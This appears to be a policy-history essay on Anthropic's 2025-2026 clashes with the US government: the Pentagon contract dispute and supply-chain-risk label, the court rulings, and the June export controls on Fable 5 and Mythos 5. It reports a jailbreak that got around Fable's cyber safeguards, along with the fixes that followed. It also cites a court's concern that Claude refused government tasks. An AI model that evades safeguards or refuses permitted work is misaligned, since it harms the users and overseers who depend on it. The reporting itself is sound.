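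AE Studio appealed to conservatives' desire to preserve institutions and values that took generations to build, arguing that an AI system nobody controls would threaten all of them. It also argued that America would gain nothing by beating China to a system that did not stay under American control. It presented alignment as research that makes AI more useful, so its listeners did not have to choose between safety and technological leadership. AE Studio says these listeners became noticeably more engaged, began suggesting solutions themselves and were receptive to a publicly funded research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

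This is encouraging but weak evidence. AE Studio judged its own success, named none of the people it had persuaded and did not link any bill or vote to the meetings. It mainly asked for funding for unconventional alignment research, which it openly acknowledged doing itself. Research funding is also much easier for a Republican to accept than regulation. Still, its warning against "feigning allegiance" is credible because following it makes outreach harder. AE Studio wanted more real conservatives to explain AI risk, and few people in the movement could do that.

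Dean Ball thinks AI safety advocates would find a good audience among conservatives. Ball spent five months in Trump's White House, where he was the main staff writer of the AI Action Plan, and then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, that "AI doomers" are "actually more at home on the political right". He says many progressive critics dislike technology companies too much to believe those companies are about to build something momentous. People who think AI is mostly hype have no reason to fear that it will escape control.

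Ball's argument is stronger on why part of the left is a poor fit for AI safety than on why the right is a good one. Some prominent figures on the left, such as Senator Bernie Sanders, take catastrophic risk seriously. Ball opposes most proposals to regulate AI and thinks a rogue model is unlikely, so someone can share his view of AI's importance without wanting the laws that Anthropic wants.

Parts of the religious right have come to worry about AI in their own terms. *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Vance used the phrase in September 2026. *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans* (CBN News, 2026), from the Christian broadcaster CBN, covered his warning of a "Frankenstein" alongside reports of AI systems behaving unexpectedly. AE Studio had mostly talked about national strength, and its account did not mention religion. Anthropic would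 have found Vance's language awkward to use, though Clark's phrase "mysterious creature" was similar.

### Whether outreach could have prevented the hostility

Some people in the movement doubt that they could have kept AI safety out of party conflict. Climate campaigners appealed to everyone's interest in a habitable planet, and the issue still became partisan. Industries that stood to lose from carbon taxes had a reason to portray it as a left-wing cause, and the usual remedies, regulation and international agreement, already appealed to the left. AI safety has similar weaknesses. Leading the Future's donors have a financial interest in defeating state laws, and regulating big companies sounds like a Democratic idea whoever proposes it.

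This is a good reason not to blame the movement for everything, but AI is not yet as partisan as climate change. Marsha Blackburn and Hawley have opposed the industry on major questions, and almost all Senate Republicans voted against the moratorium. Few voters choose a party because of AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 0.5% named AI or data centres as their most important issue. Republican politicians therefore still have some freedom to take different positions, and an advocate who understands them could make a difference. No outside interest forced Amodei to make the "feudal warlord" post, at least.

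A company that adopts one party's language may also lose the other party's trust. If Anthropic privately tells Republicans that safety is about beating China, it should expect Democrats to hear of it. The China argument also has policy consequences beyond support for export controls and research funding, because it supports the claim that America must not slow down, which opponents of regulation use constantly. Anthropic needs Democrats more after the November midterms than it did in 2025, and they don't all talk about AI the same way either. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the new majority to divide because so many different types of Democrats won.

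Having different people speak to each party reduces this problem. A conservative think tank can argue from national strength and a labour group from workers' interests, and neither has to pretend. Anthropic has taken a small step towards this by asking Ball's think tank and two other organisations to help review how Claude handles political conversations and free expression. The review lets conservatives help check the model, which may reassure them more than a score Anthropic calculates itself.

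Sacks wanted to stop states from regulating AI, while Anthropic supported a state law. This policy disagreement is the strongest reason to doubt that better language would have helped. Amodei's October statement already used much of the administration's vocabulary, but a little over a year later Vance was still using Claude as his example of progressive bias. OpenAI's good relations with the White House, despite Lehane's background, also suggest that policy mattered more than presentation.

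But one defensive statement is weak evidence of what years of patient contact might have done. Sacks also spoke for only one part of the right. In the speech where he criticised Claude, Vance asked of AI systems, "who do they answer to?" People who worry about losing control of AI ask much the same question, though their concern is the machines themselves and Vance's was a few progressive executives. Anthropic could have discussed that question with conservatives like Vance without giving up its support for SB 53. It would have had much less to discuss with Sacks, whose main complaint was that law.

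Agreement on values is also different from loyalty. In June 2026, when officials were complaining about Anthropic's conduct, Fortune (2026) wrote that the company had staked its survival on being "technically correct in a town that runs on loyalty". A conservative argument for AI safety might win over a senator who distrusts Silicon Valley, but it would do less to win over an official who wants to know whether the company will stand by the president. Anthropic could satisfy that official only by dropping its objections.

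## The Pentagon contract dispute of 2026

During a contract negotiation, the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for anything lawful. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal weapons that act without human control. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then did much more than end the contract. The disagreement over terms, the hostility between the people involved and the severity of the punishment had partly separate causes. Better relationships could have changed some of these more easily than others.

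### The agreement and the demand

Anthropic worked well with the military before the dispute. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* reports that the company reached the Pentagon's classified systems in 2024 with help from Palantir, a defence software company, and Amazon, an Anthropic investor that had built secure computing for the intelligence agencies. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

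Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, later described the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon's security agency had cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. The company's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but had always banned the two disputed uses. The Pentagon had not treated those bans as a security risk.

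In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions. It kept the ban on mass surveillance because, Dario Amodei argued, AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for. For example, the Pentagon can already collect people's social media posts and gun permits, as Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* noted, and AI could make far more use of them. Anthropic kept the ban on autonomous weapons because it did not think Claude was reliable enough for them.

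Pentagon officials replied that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. They also said the exceptions had too many grey areas to be workable. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts within 180 days.

A friendlier company would probably have faced the same demand, because the order covered every AI supplier. By February, Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to drop their safeguards for unclassified work. Anthropic also had access to officials. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, exchanged emails and draft language from early December to 4 March, and Lin found the exchanges consistently respectful.

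### From disagreement to hostility

On 3 January American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that used Claude. Metz wrote in *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* that tensions rose after a newspaper reported on 15 February that Anthropic had raised concerns about the raid with Palantir. Michael later told the court that, in a comment to a software vendor, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude. He did not identify any attempt to stop it, and before the punishment Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

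The other grievance concerned a hypothetical nuclear attack. According to a defence official, Michael asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a missile heading for the United States, and Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called the account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. In court, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but an official imagining a missile arriving within minutes could easily interpret this as a demand for veto power.

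Better relationships could have helped most at this stage. Both grievances rested on disputed reports of conversations, and an official who trusted Amodei might have accepted his explanation. However, senior defence officials may not have wanted an explanation. A source told Axios that Anthropic had long exasperated them and that they "embraced the opportunity to pick a public fight".

Anthropic's leaders added to the friction. During the talks, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. He also compared the administration's policy on chip exports to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", and he met Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who wanted to limit those exports. Yet the company was also courting Trump's circle. It brought on a former senior aide to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and sought money from 1789 Capital,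 an investment fund where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. The fund turned Anthropic down, according to two people cited in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Critics may be right that the company should have built such ties earlier, but it could only have done so with people who were willing.

In January, Hegseth said publicly that he would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In mid-February, a senior Pentagon official told Axios that the department would make sure Anthropic faced consequences.

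Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck of Anthropic, whose description the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the bans. These threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, and Michael responded on X that Amodei had a "God-complex".

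Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* reports that nearly everyone else in the talks thought Claude would have become the military's default AI if these two men had not clashed. Many of them wanted a deal and had a reason to blame personalities. Different leaders would still have had to settle the dispute over the bans, though they might have done it without an ultimatum.

### The label and the wider ban

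At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. In his post, he called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Shortly after five, Hegseth posted a statement accusing Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal". He told his department to label it a supply chain risk and forbade military contractors to do any business with it. Taken literally, the ban applied to Amazon and Google, which are defence contractors and two of Anthropic's biggest investors.

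The Pentagon completed the paperwork afterwards. Michael finished a four-page risk memo on Monday 2 March, Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. A court refused to suspend the label in April, which some reports mistakenly give as the date it was imposed. Rinehart (2026) pointed out in *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* that Hegseth's January order had allowed 180 days for new contract terms, and that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic after 53 days.

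A cabinet ally could do little for Anthropic once Trump had posted; any ally would have had to reach Trump or Hegseth before the deadline. Several agencies began cutting off Claude the day Trump posted. On 2 March, even Scott Bessent, whom Axios' sources later called a more reasonable counterpart than Hegseth, announced that the Treasury was ending all use of Anthropic's products.

The disagreement over terms explains why the Pentagon might have wanted another supplier, but not its other measures against Anthropic. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic, which had annual revenue of about $14 billion, but the company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, said before the deadline that the answer was simply "to cancel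 the contract". Rinehart similarly thought the Pentagon could reasonably insist that the state decides on lawful military uses, but could not retaliate against a company that refused the new terms.

The Pentagon may have made the harsher choice to gain bargaining power as well as out of anger. Officials said xAI had already signed a deal for classified work, but OpenAI and Google had not, and Axios observed that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic set the tone for its talks with other suppliers. Anyone who argued for leniency would have been asking Hegseth to give up bargaining power over OpenAI and Google.

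Sam Altman argued for leniency, telling the Pentagon that the label would have a chilling effect on its relationship with the technology industry, Metz reported. Altman was on good terms with the administration and was negotiating to supply what Anthropic would not, but Hegseth applied the label anyway. This is some evidence that access to the administration could not prevent the punishment. It is not conclusive, because officials risk little by ignoring a plea on behalf of a rival, and it is unclear how hard Altman pressed.

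### OpenAI's terms and Anthropic's

Altman started his own talks with the Pentagon on 25 February and announced an agreement hours after Anthropic's deadline passed. OpenAI also objected to mass surveillance of Americans and to autonomous weapons, but it accepted use of its systems for any lawful purpose and said it would protect its principles with technical guardrails. Three days later it announced an amendment on surveillance. The table draws on Metz's account of OpenAI's agreement and on Lin's order for Anthropic's position.

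| Issue | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most restrictions dropped, two kept | Any lawful purpose |
| Surveillance of Americans | Contract bans mass surveillance | As amended, systems "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | Contract bans lethal autonomous warfare | OpenAI relies on technical guardrails |
| Enforcement | Contract only; Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude | Guardrails; OpenAI can cancel service and sue for damages |
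| Intelligence agencies | Already using Claude | Pentagon assurance that defence intelligence agencies will not use the technology |

The companies' terms on surveillance are closer than the dispute suggests, but the word "intentionally" matters because, according to legal experts who spoke to Metz, the Pentagon could still collect Americans' data inadvertently while monitoring foreigners, and then analyse it. Amodei worried mainly that the law allows too much such analysis. The terms on weapons differ more. Anthropic wanted a ban in the contract, while OpenAI relied on guardrails that, as Metz noted, do not always work as designed.

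Observers who concluded that the Pentagon had a political motive, because it gave OpenAI what it had refused Anthropic, were only partly right. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful uses" standard, which a source familiar with Hegseth's thinking called his bottom line. Axios also doubted that OpenAI's exact language would have satisfied Anthropic. Still, the amendment shows that the Pentagon would write a specific limit on surveillance into a contract with a company it wanted to deal with. The Pentagon might have offered Anthropic something similar if the company had been on better terms with Hegseth. Anthropic would then have had to decide whether to accept a weaker promise on surveillance and perhaps none on weapons.

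### The leaked message and Anthropic's supporters

In a message to staff dated 27 February, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon said about them as "straight up lies". He also wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump, unlike OpenAI's president, who had donated to Trump's super PAC. The Information published the message on 4 March, and Amodei later apologised for it.

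The leak may have spoiled a settlement, but it cannot have caused the label, which Hegseth had signed the day before. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here". On 5 March Michael announced that there were no active negotiations. The timing suggests that the leak may have ended the talks, though Hegseth might have rejected the draft anyway. If the leak did end them, more lobbying would not have saved them, and Amodei would instead have needed to be more careful in what he wrote to a large staff.

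More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. But trade associations for government contractors supported Anthropic in court, as did employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage open debate among the people who best understood the technology.

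Anthropic also had support from conservatives. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists briefs in support of Anthropic from Ball's think tank, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation and a group of Catholic theologians, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union and 149 former judges. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute was the only outsider to file a brief for the government. Ball and his think tank asked to join the case three days after Anthropic sued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic's allies on the right were willing to defend it in public, but they came forward after the decision, which was Hegseth's to make.

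### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each label in a different court on 9 March.

| | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military procurement | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 supply chain law |
| Measures under review | The § 3252 label, Trump's ban and Hegseth's ban on business with contractors | The § 4713 label |
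| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Reason for the Pentagon's action | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Inadequate | Prompt and fair |

Sections 3252 and 4713 define a supply chain risk differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts and hacking, not at a company that openly insisted on contract terms. Section 4713 refers to "any person" and includes someone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, which made the government's case easier. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, by Frazier (2026), objects that the D.C. Circuit relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

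Lin also had more to review. The government's lawyers admitted that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic. They gave up the claim that the company could interfere with a model already in use, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. In her order, Lin also found serious procedural faults. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. The records contained no discussion of less drastic measures, although § 3252 requires one.

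The D.C. Circuit took a broader view of the danger. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing Claude as a risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the majority noted restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. Lin's order describes one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but it involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one made for national security work. A model that refuses tasks could still endanger an operation, but OpenAI's technical guardrails raise the same concern.

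Both courts had to decide why the Pentagon acted, which also matters for the charge that Anthropic neglected politics. Lin thought the company's public criticism was decisive. Michael had complained in his memo of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the punishment came the day after Amodei publicly refused. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a term the Pentagon considered essential. If Lin is right, a company that refused more quietly, or had allies who could calm Hegseth, might have lost only the contract. But Anthropic could have avoided the label only by accepting the term if the majority is right.

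The evidence does not settle this, because Anthropic refused the term and criticised the Pentagon's position in public at the same time. No company refused in private, which would have made a useful comparison. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority's case, since it let Anthropic avoid the threatened measures by accepting the term, and it came two days before Amodei's public refusal. Lin replied that the threat first arose after the dispute had reached the press. She also read a government filing as an admission that accepting the term would not have saved the company, which is hard to reconcile with the ultimatum. Her explanation accounts better for the severity of the measures than for the break itself, because a refused contract term gives no reason to ban Claude from agencies with no role in national security.

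The judges also differed in how far they would defer to the Pentagon. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the label, it weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. Trump appointed Katsas and Neomi Rao, who formed the September majority, and Biden appointed Lin. But the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, was also a Republican appointee, chosen by George H. W. Bush. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing she called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic.

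Thayer, who had filed the brief for the government, criticised Lin's decision too. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, and Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to do so.

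On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

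For now, Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on business with contractors, but the § 4713 label still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision increases uncertainty for contractors in general. If the decision stands, a supplier that refuses the Pentagon's terms will depend more on the defense secretary's goodwill and have more reason to cultivate it.

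## The June 2026 export controls and the repair of relations

About seven weeks after Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label, Anthropic and the White House were talking again because of a new model, though the company was still suing over the label. In June they clashed again over the same family of models, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls and Anthropic took its two most advanced products offline.

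### Mythos and the spring thaw

Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026. The model can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a complete attack without human help, and the company considered it too dangerous for the general public. Anthropic let trusted organisations use Mythos through a programme called Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems before hackers had anything similar. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Glasswing began with 12 American technology and financial firms, and that Anthropic added about 40 software companies after consulting US security agencies.

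Bessent worried that such a model could help criminals break into the financial system, and Wiles took his concern seriously, according to Axios. The two met Amodei at the White House on 17 April. A Trump adviser told Axios that "everyone's complaining" about the quarrel, so Wiles would hear Amodei out and look for a way forward. Another source said both sides wanted to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from Anthropic's dealings with the rest of the government. The White House and Anthropic each called the meeting productive.

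The government wanted Mythos. Axios reported that some intelligence agencies and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency were already testing it, and that the Treasury was among those asking for it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) also described an administration seeking wider access. One unnamed official said every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic. Another, who disliked the company, complained that it was successfully using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government". An admirer and a critic inside the government therefore gave much the same explanation for the thaw, which makes that explanation more credible.

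Anthropic had also hired consultants from Trump's circle by then, which Axios cited as a reason to expect a deal. But the White House committed to little. An official told Fortune (2026) that any new technology for federal use would first need a period of technical evaluation.

### From the access list to the export controls

Trust began to fail again before June. Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that would get Mythos, and the administration approved the list. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, one of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls at this point. A source close to Anthropic says the company cut off the telecoms firm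 without any such threat.

The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released its next models. If so, the events of 11 and 12 June prompted a measure that some officials already wanted.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It limited Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and made Fable 5 available to the public, with safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and told Anthropic.

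On 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Bessent. He did so that day, and stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading lab's models. Herrera and Nolan got this account from two sources familiar with Amazon. Those sources had a reason to make the warning sound incidental, because it badly hurt a company that Amazon partly owns. A Reuters source, cited in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), described Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week.

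On Friday 12 June the administration told Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. Amodei declined to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and Bessent told him he was making "a bad decision", according to a Politico report cited in Kahn (2026), *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government*.

Lutnick's order reached the company at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get government approval before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. US export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not check the nationality of its users, so by 10 p.m. it had turned both models off for everyone, although Lutnick had not formally banned Fable.

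The US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, called the order an escalation and advised other developers to consider whether they needed a way to verify users' nationality. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground" because Lutnick relied on powers not designed for publicly available AI systems. Anthropic could have sued, but both models would probably have stayed offline until a judge suspended the order or the government withdrew it.

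### The two accounts

Officials said Anthropic was dismissive and could not talk to them, while Anthropic said the order was sudden and concerned a minor problem in a product the government had agreed to. The table lists their disagreements and who made each claim. It draws on Kahn, Herrera and Nolan, and Axios' *They screwed us*, which quotes most of the unnamed officials. Only one charge in the table comes from a named official, David Sacks, who made it in a 13 June post reported by the American Bazaar.

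| Question | Officials' account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Was the release of Fable proper? | Anthropic failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity (unnamed officials) | The government explicitly approved it (the company) |
| Did Anthropic have any warning? | Officials had threatened export controls over Mythos about two weeks earlier (White House) | It had no sign that the government saw Fable as a threat (unnamed source) |
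| How did it react to the jailbreak? | Amodei said the risk was not serious and refused to fix it (Sacks) | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue (unnamed source) |
| Was Amodei available? | He was aloof and hard to reach (unnamed officials) | He was on the phone within 75 minutes of the White House's call (the company) |

Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's claim of explicit approval. In its public statements of 12 and 30 June, the company described extensive testing with the government before the launch but did not mention an approval. Both sides may be telling the truth, because Anthropic dealt with several offices in the ten weeks before the end of June: the national cyber director, the White House science office, the Treasury, Commerce and the security agencies. One office could have agreed to the release while another still objected, especially since Bessent and Cairncross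 disagreed about who should be in charge.

Whether Amodei refused to act depends partly on what officials were asking for. Anthropic took more than two weeks to build a new safeguard and get the controls lifted, so it could hardly have produced a reliable fix in 90 minutes. The demand to fix or withdraw Fable within that time was therefore effectively a demand to withdraw it, which Amodei refused. He could have done so and still been willing to repair the model. If the 90 minutes ran from the White House's first call, an answer after 75 minutes left almost no time to discuss a compromise.

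Anthropic has the better technical argument. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable had found, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. These are Anthropic's own tests, but more than 100 independent cybersecurity experts also said in an open letter that the jailbreak exposed nothing new. Officials continued to insist that the jailbreak was dangerous.

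Being right about the jailbreak did not help Anthropic, partly because of its own earlier warnings. An official told Politico that a company can't tell everyone its product "might destroy the world" and expect the government to stay away. The point is fair, but Anthropic had not asked the government to stay away. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". The company objected that Lutnick's order met none of these conditions and gave no details of the security concern.

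Officials also complained about Anthropic's manner. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic and the administration "just speak in different languages". The same source said that if nobody could make the models impossible to jailbreak, the solution might be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". By this account, an official's comfort might be a condition for selling a product, and no company could document that in an application. But one anonymous remark can't establish why Lutnick acted.

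### The argument over an outside expert

After the models went offline, Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, to examine the jailbreak research. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, pointed out on X that Moussouris's profile listed her pronouns and showed her in a hat supporting Democrats. "These people really just don't get it," he wrote of Anthropic. Chris Krebs then vouched for her skills, which made matters worse. Trump had fired Krebs as a senior cybersecurity official in November 2020 for contradicting his claims of election fraud. Axios wrote that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat".

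None of these objections was about her competence, and they came too late to explain the controls, which were already in force. Anthropic still made an avoidable mistake, because an outside review was useful mainly if it persuaded sceptical officials. By June the company employed several Republicans and had retained Ballard Partners, any of whom could have predicted the reaction. Anthropic either did not ask them or did not take their advice, so hiring well-connected people was not enough.

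### How Anthropic got the controls lifted

Anthropic began with technical talks, holding virtual meetings with White House officials from the Friday of the order. Senior staff were in Washington by the Sunday. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flies Staff To Washington To Patch Up White House Dispute* relayed a report that both sides were eager to settle. The delegation included Logan Graham, who tests models for dangerous abilities; Dave Orr, the head of safeguards; and Nicholas Carlini, a leading security researcher. They were to meet the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, and Anthropic also had meetings scheduled with the CIA and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse.

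Trump's position changed later that week. On Wednesday he and Amodei attended a discussion at the G7 summit in France, where Sam Altman sat beside Trump and Amodei sat across the table. On Thursday Politico reported that Anthropic and the government were working on a deal to restore access to the models. In an interview published on Friday 19 June, Trump said he might have seen Anthropic as a national security threat a week earlier but no longer did (Reuters, *Trump tells Axios he no longer views Anthropic as national security threat*, 2026). He also said the company had "behaved very responsibly" (Constantin, *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*, 2026).

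Amodei made the early phone calls but then stepped back, and Anthropic put Tom Brown and Sarah Heck in charge of the negotiations. Brown, a co-founder, had been securing computing capacity for the company. Heck was the head of public policy, and conservatives had attacked her appointment in March. Officials were willing to deal with her anyway, which suggests that they objected more to Amodei himself than to Democrats in general.

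On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to *Expect Claude Fable 5 to Be Turned Back on* (Pearl, 2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to Fable and the answers it gives. Anthropic says that in more than 99% of cases the classifier stops the technique Amazon reported, though it also blocks programmers' harmless requests more often. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought that of the old safeguards, the new classifier probably removed little danger. But it helped in the negotiations by giving Lutnick a concrete reason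 to reverse his order without admitting that the order had been a mistake.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, an advance look at its reports on hostile hackers, and staff and computing power for joint research. Fortune (2026) read this as an attempt to settle security concerns before a release and so avoid further delays. Some of these commitments continued work that Anthropic had been doing with the government for almost two years.

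A proposed industry-wide scale for the severity of jailbreaks could matter more in the long run. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting it. It would score how much ability a jailbreak unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the jailbreak in that report would have scored very low on the first measure. An agreed scale would make an order like the one of 12 June harder to justify, though it would not bind a commerce secretary.

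The timing makes it hard to say which of these changes mattered most. Technical staff alone did not settle the dispute in their first few days, but their continued work contributed to the new classifier. Trump softened before Anthropic announced the classifier, so he may have been responding to the G7 meeting, to his advisers or to the criticism from security experts. Brown and Heck were negotiating throughout this period.

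### OpenAI's delayed release

On 26 June, the day Lutnick relaxed the controls on Mythos, OpenAI announced that it was holding back the wide release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. The administration asked for this even though OpenAI had much better relations with it than Anthropic did. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was the largest donor to Trump's super PAC, and Altman had just sat next to Trump at the G7.

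They may have won OpenAI gentler treatment, since it received a request and Anthropic received an order. But Anthropic had also received a request, with a very short deadline, and the order followed Amodei's refusal. The government asked OpenAI to postpone a launch, whereas it asked Anthropic to withdraw a product that customers were already using, which is more expensive and embarrassing. OpenAI had also seen the government force a rival's models offline two weeks earlier, so it knew what a refusal might lead to.

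The comparison therefore can't show how much OpenAI gained from its friendships and how much from agreeing. It does weaken the idea that the administration invented its security concerns to punish Anthropic, since officials also restricted a company they liked. They seem to have been worried about the new models in general, as Jassy said he was. Anthropic's bad relations probably affected the speed and harshness of the response more than the decision to intervene.

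### The repair, and the dinner with Trump

Brown became Anthropic's main contact with the administration over the summer. He spoke several times with Lutnick and Cairncross, and on 2 September Lutnick introduced him to ministers at a G20 meeting in North Carolina. There, Brown praised a post by Trump about the jobs and tax revenue that data centres bring. He could praise it sincerely because the company wants to build data centres quickly and had already promised to protect households from higher electricity bills.

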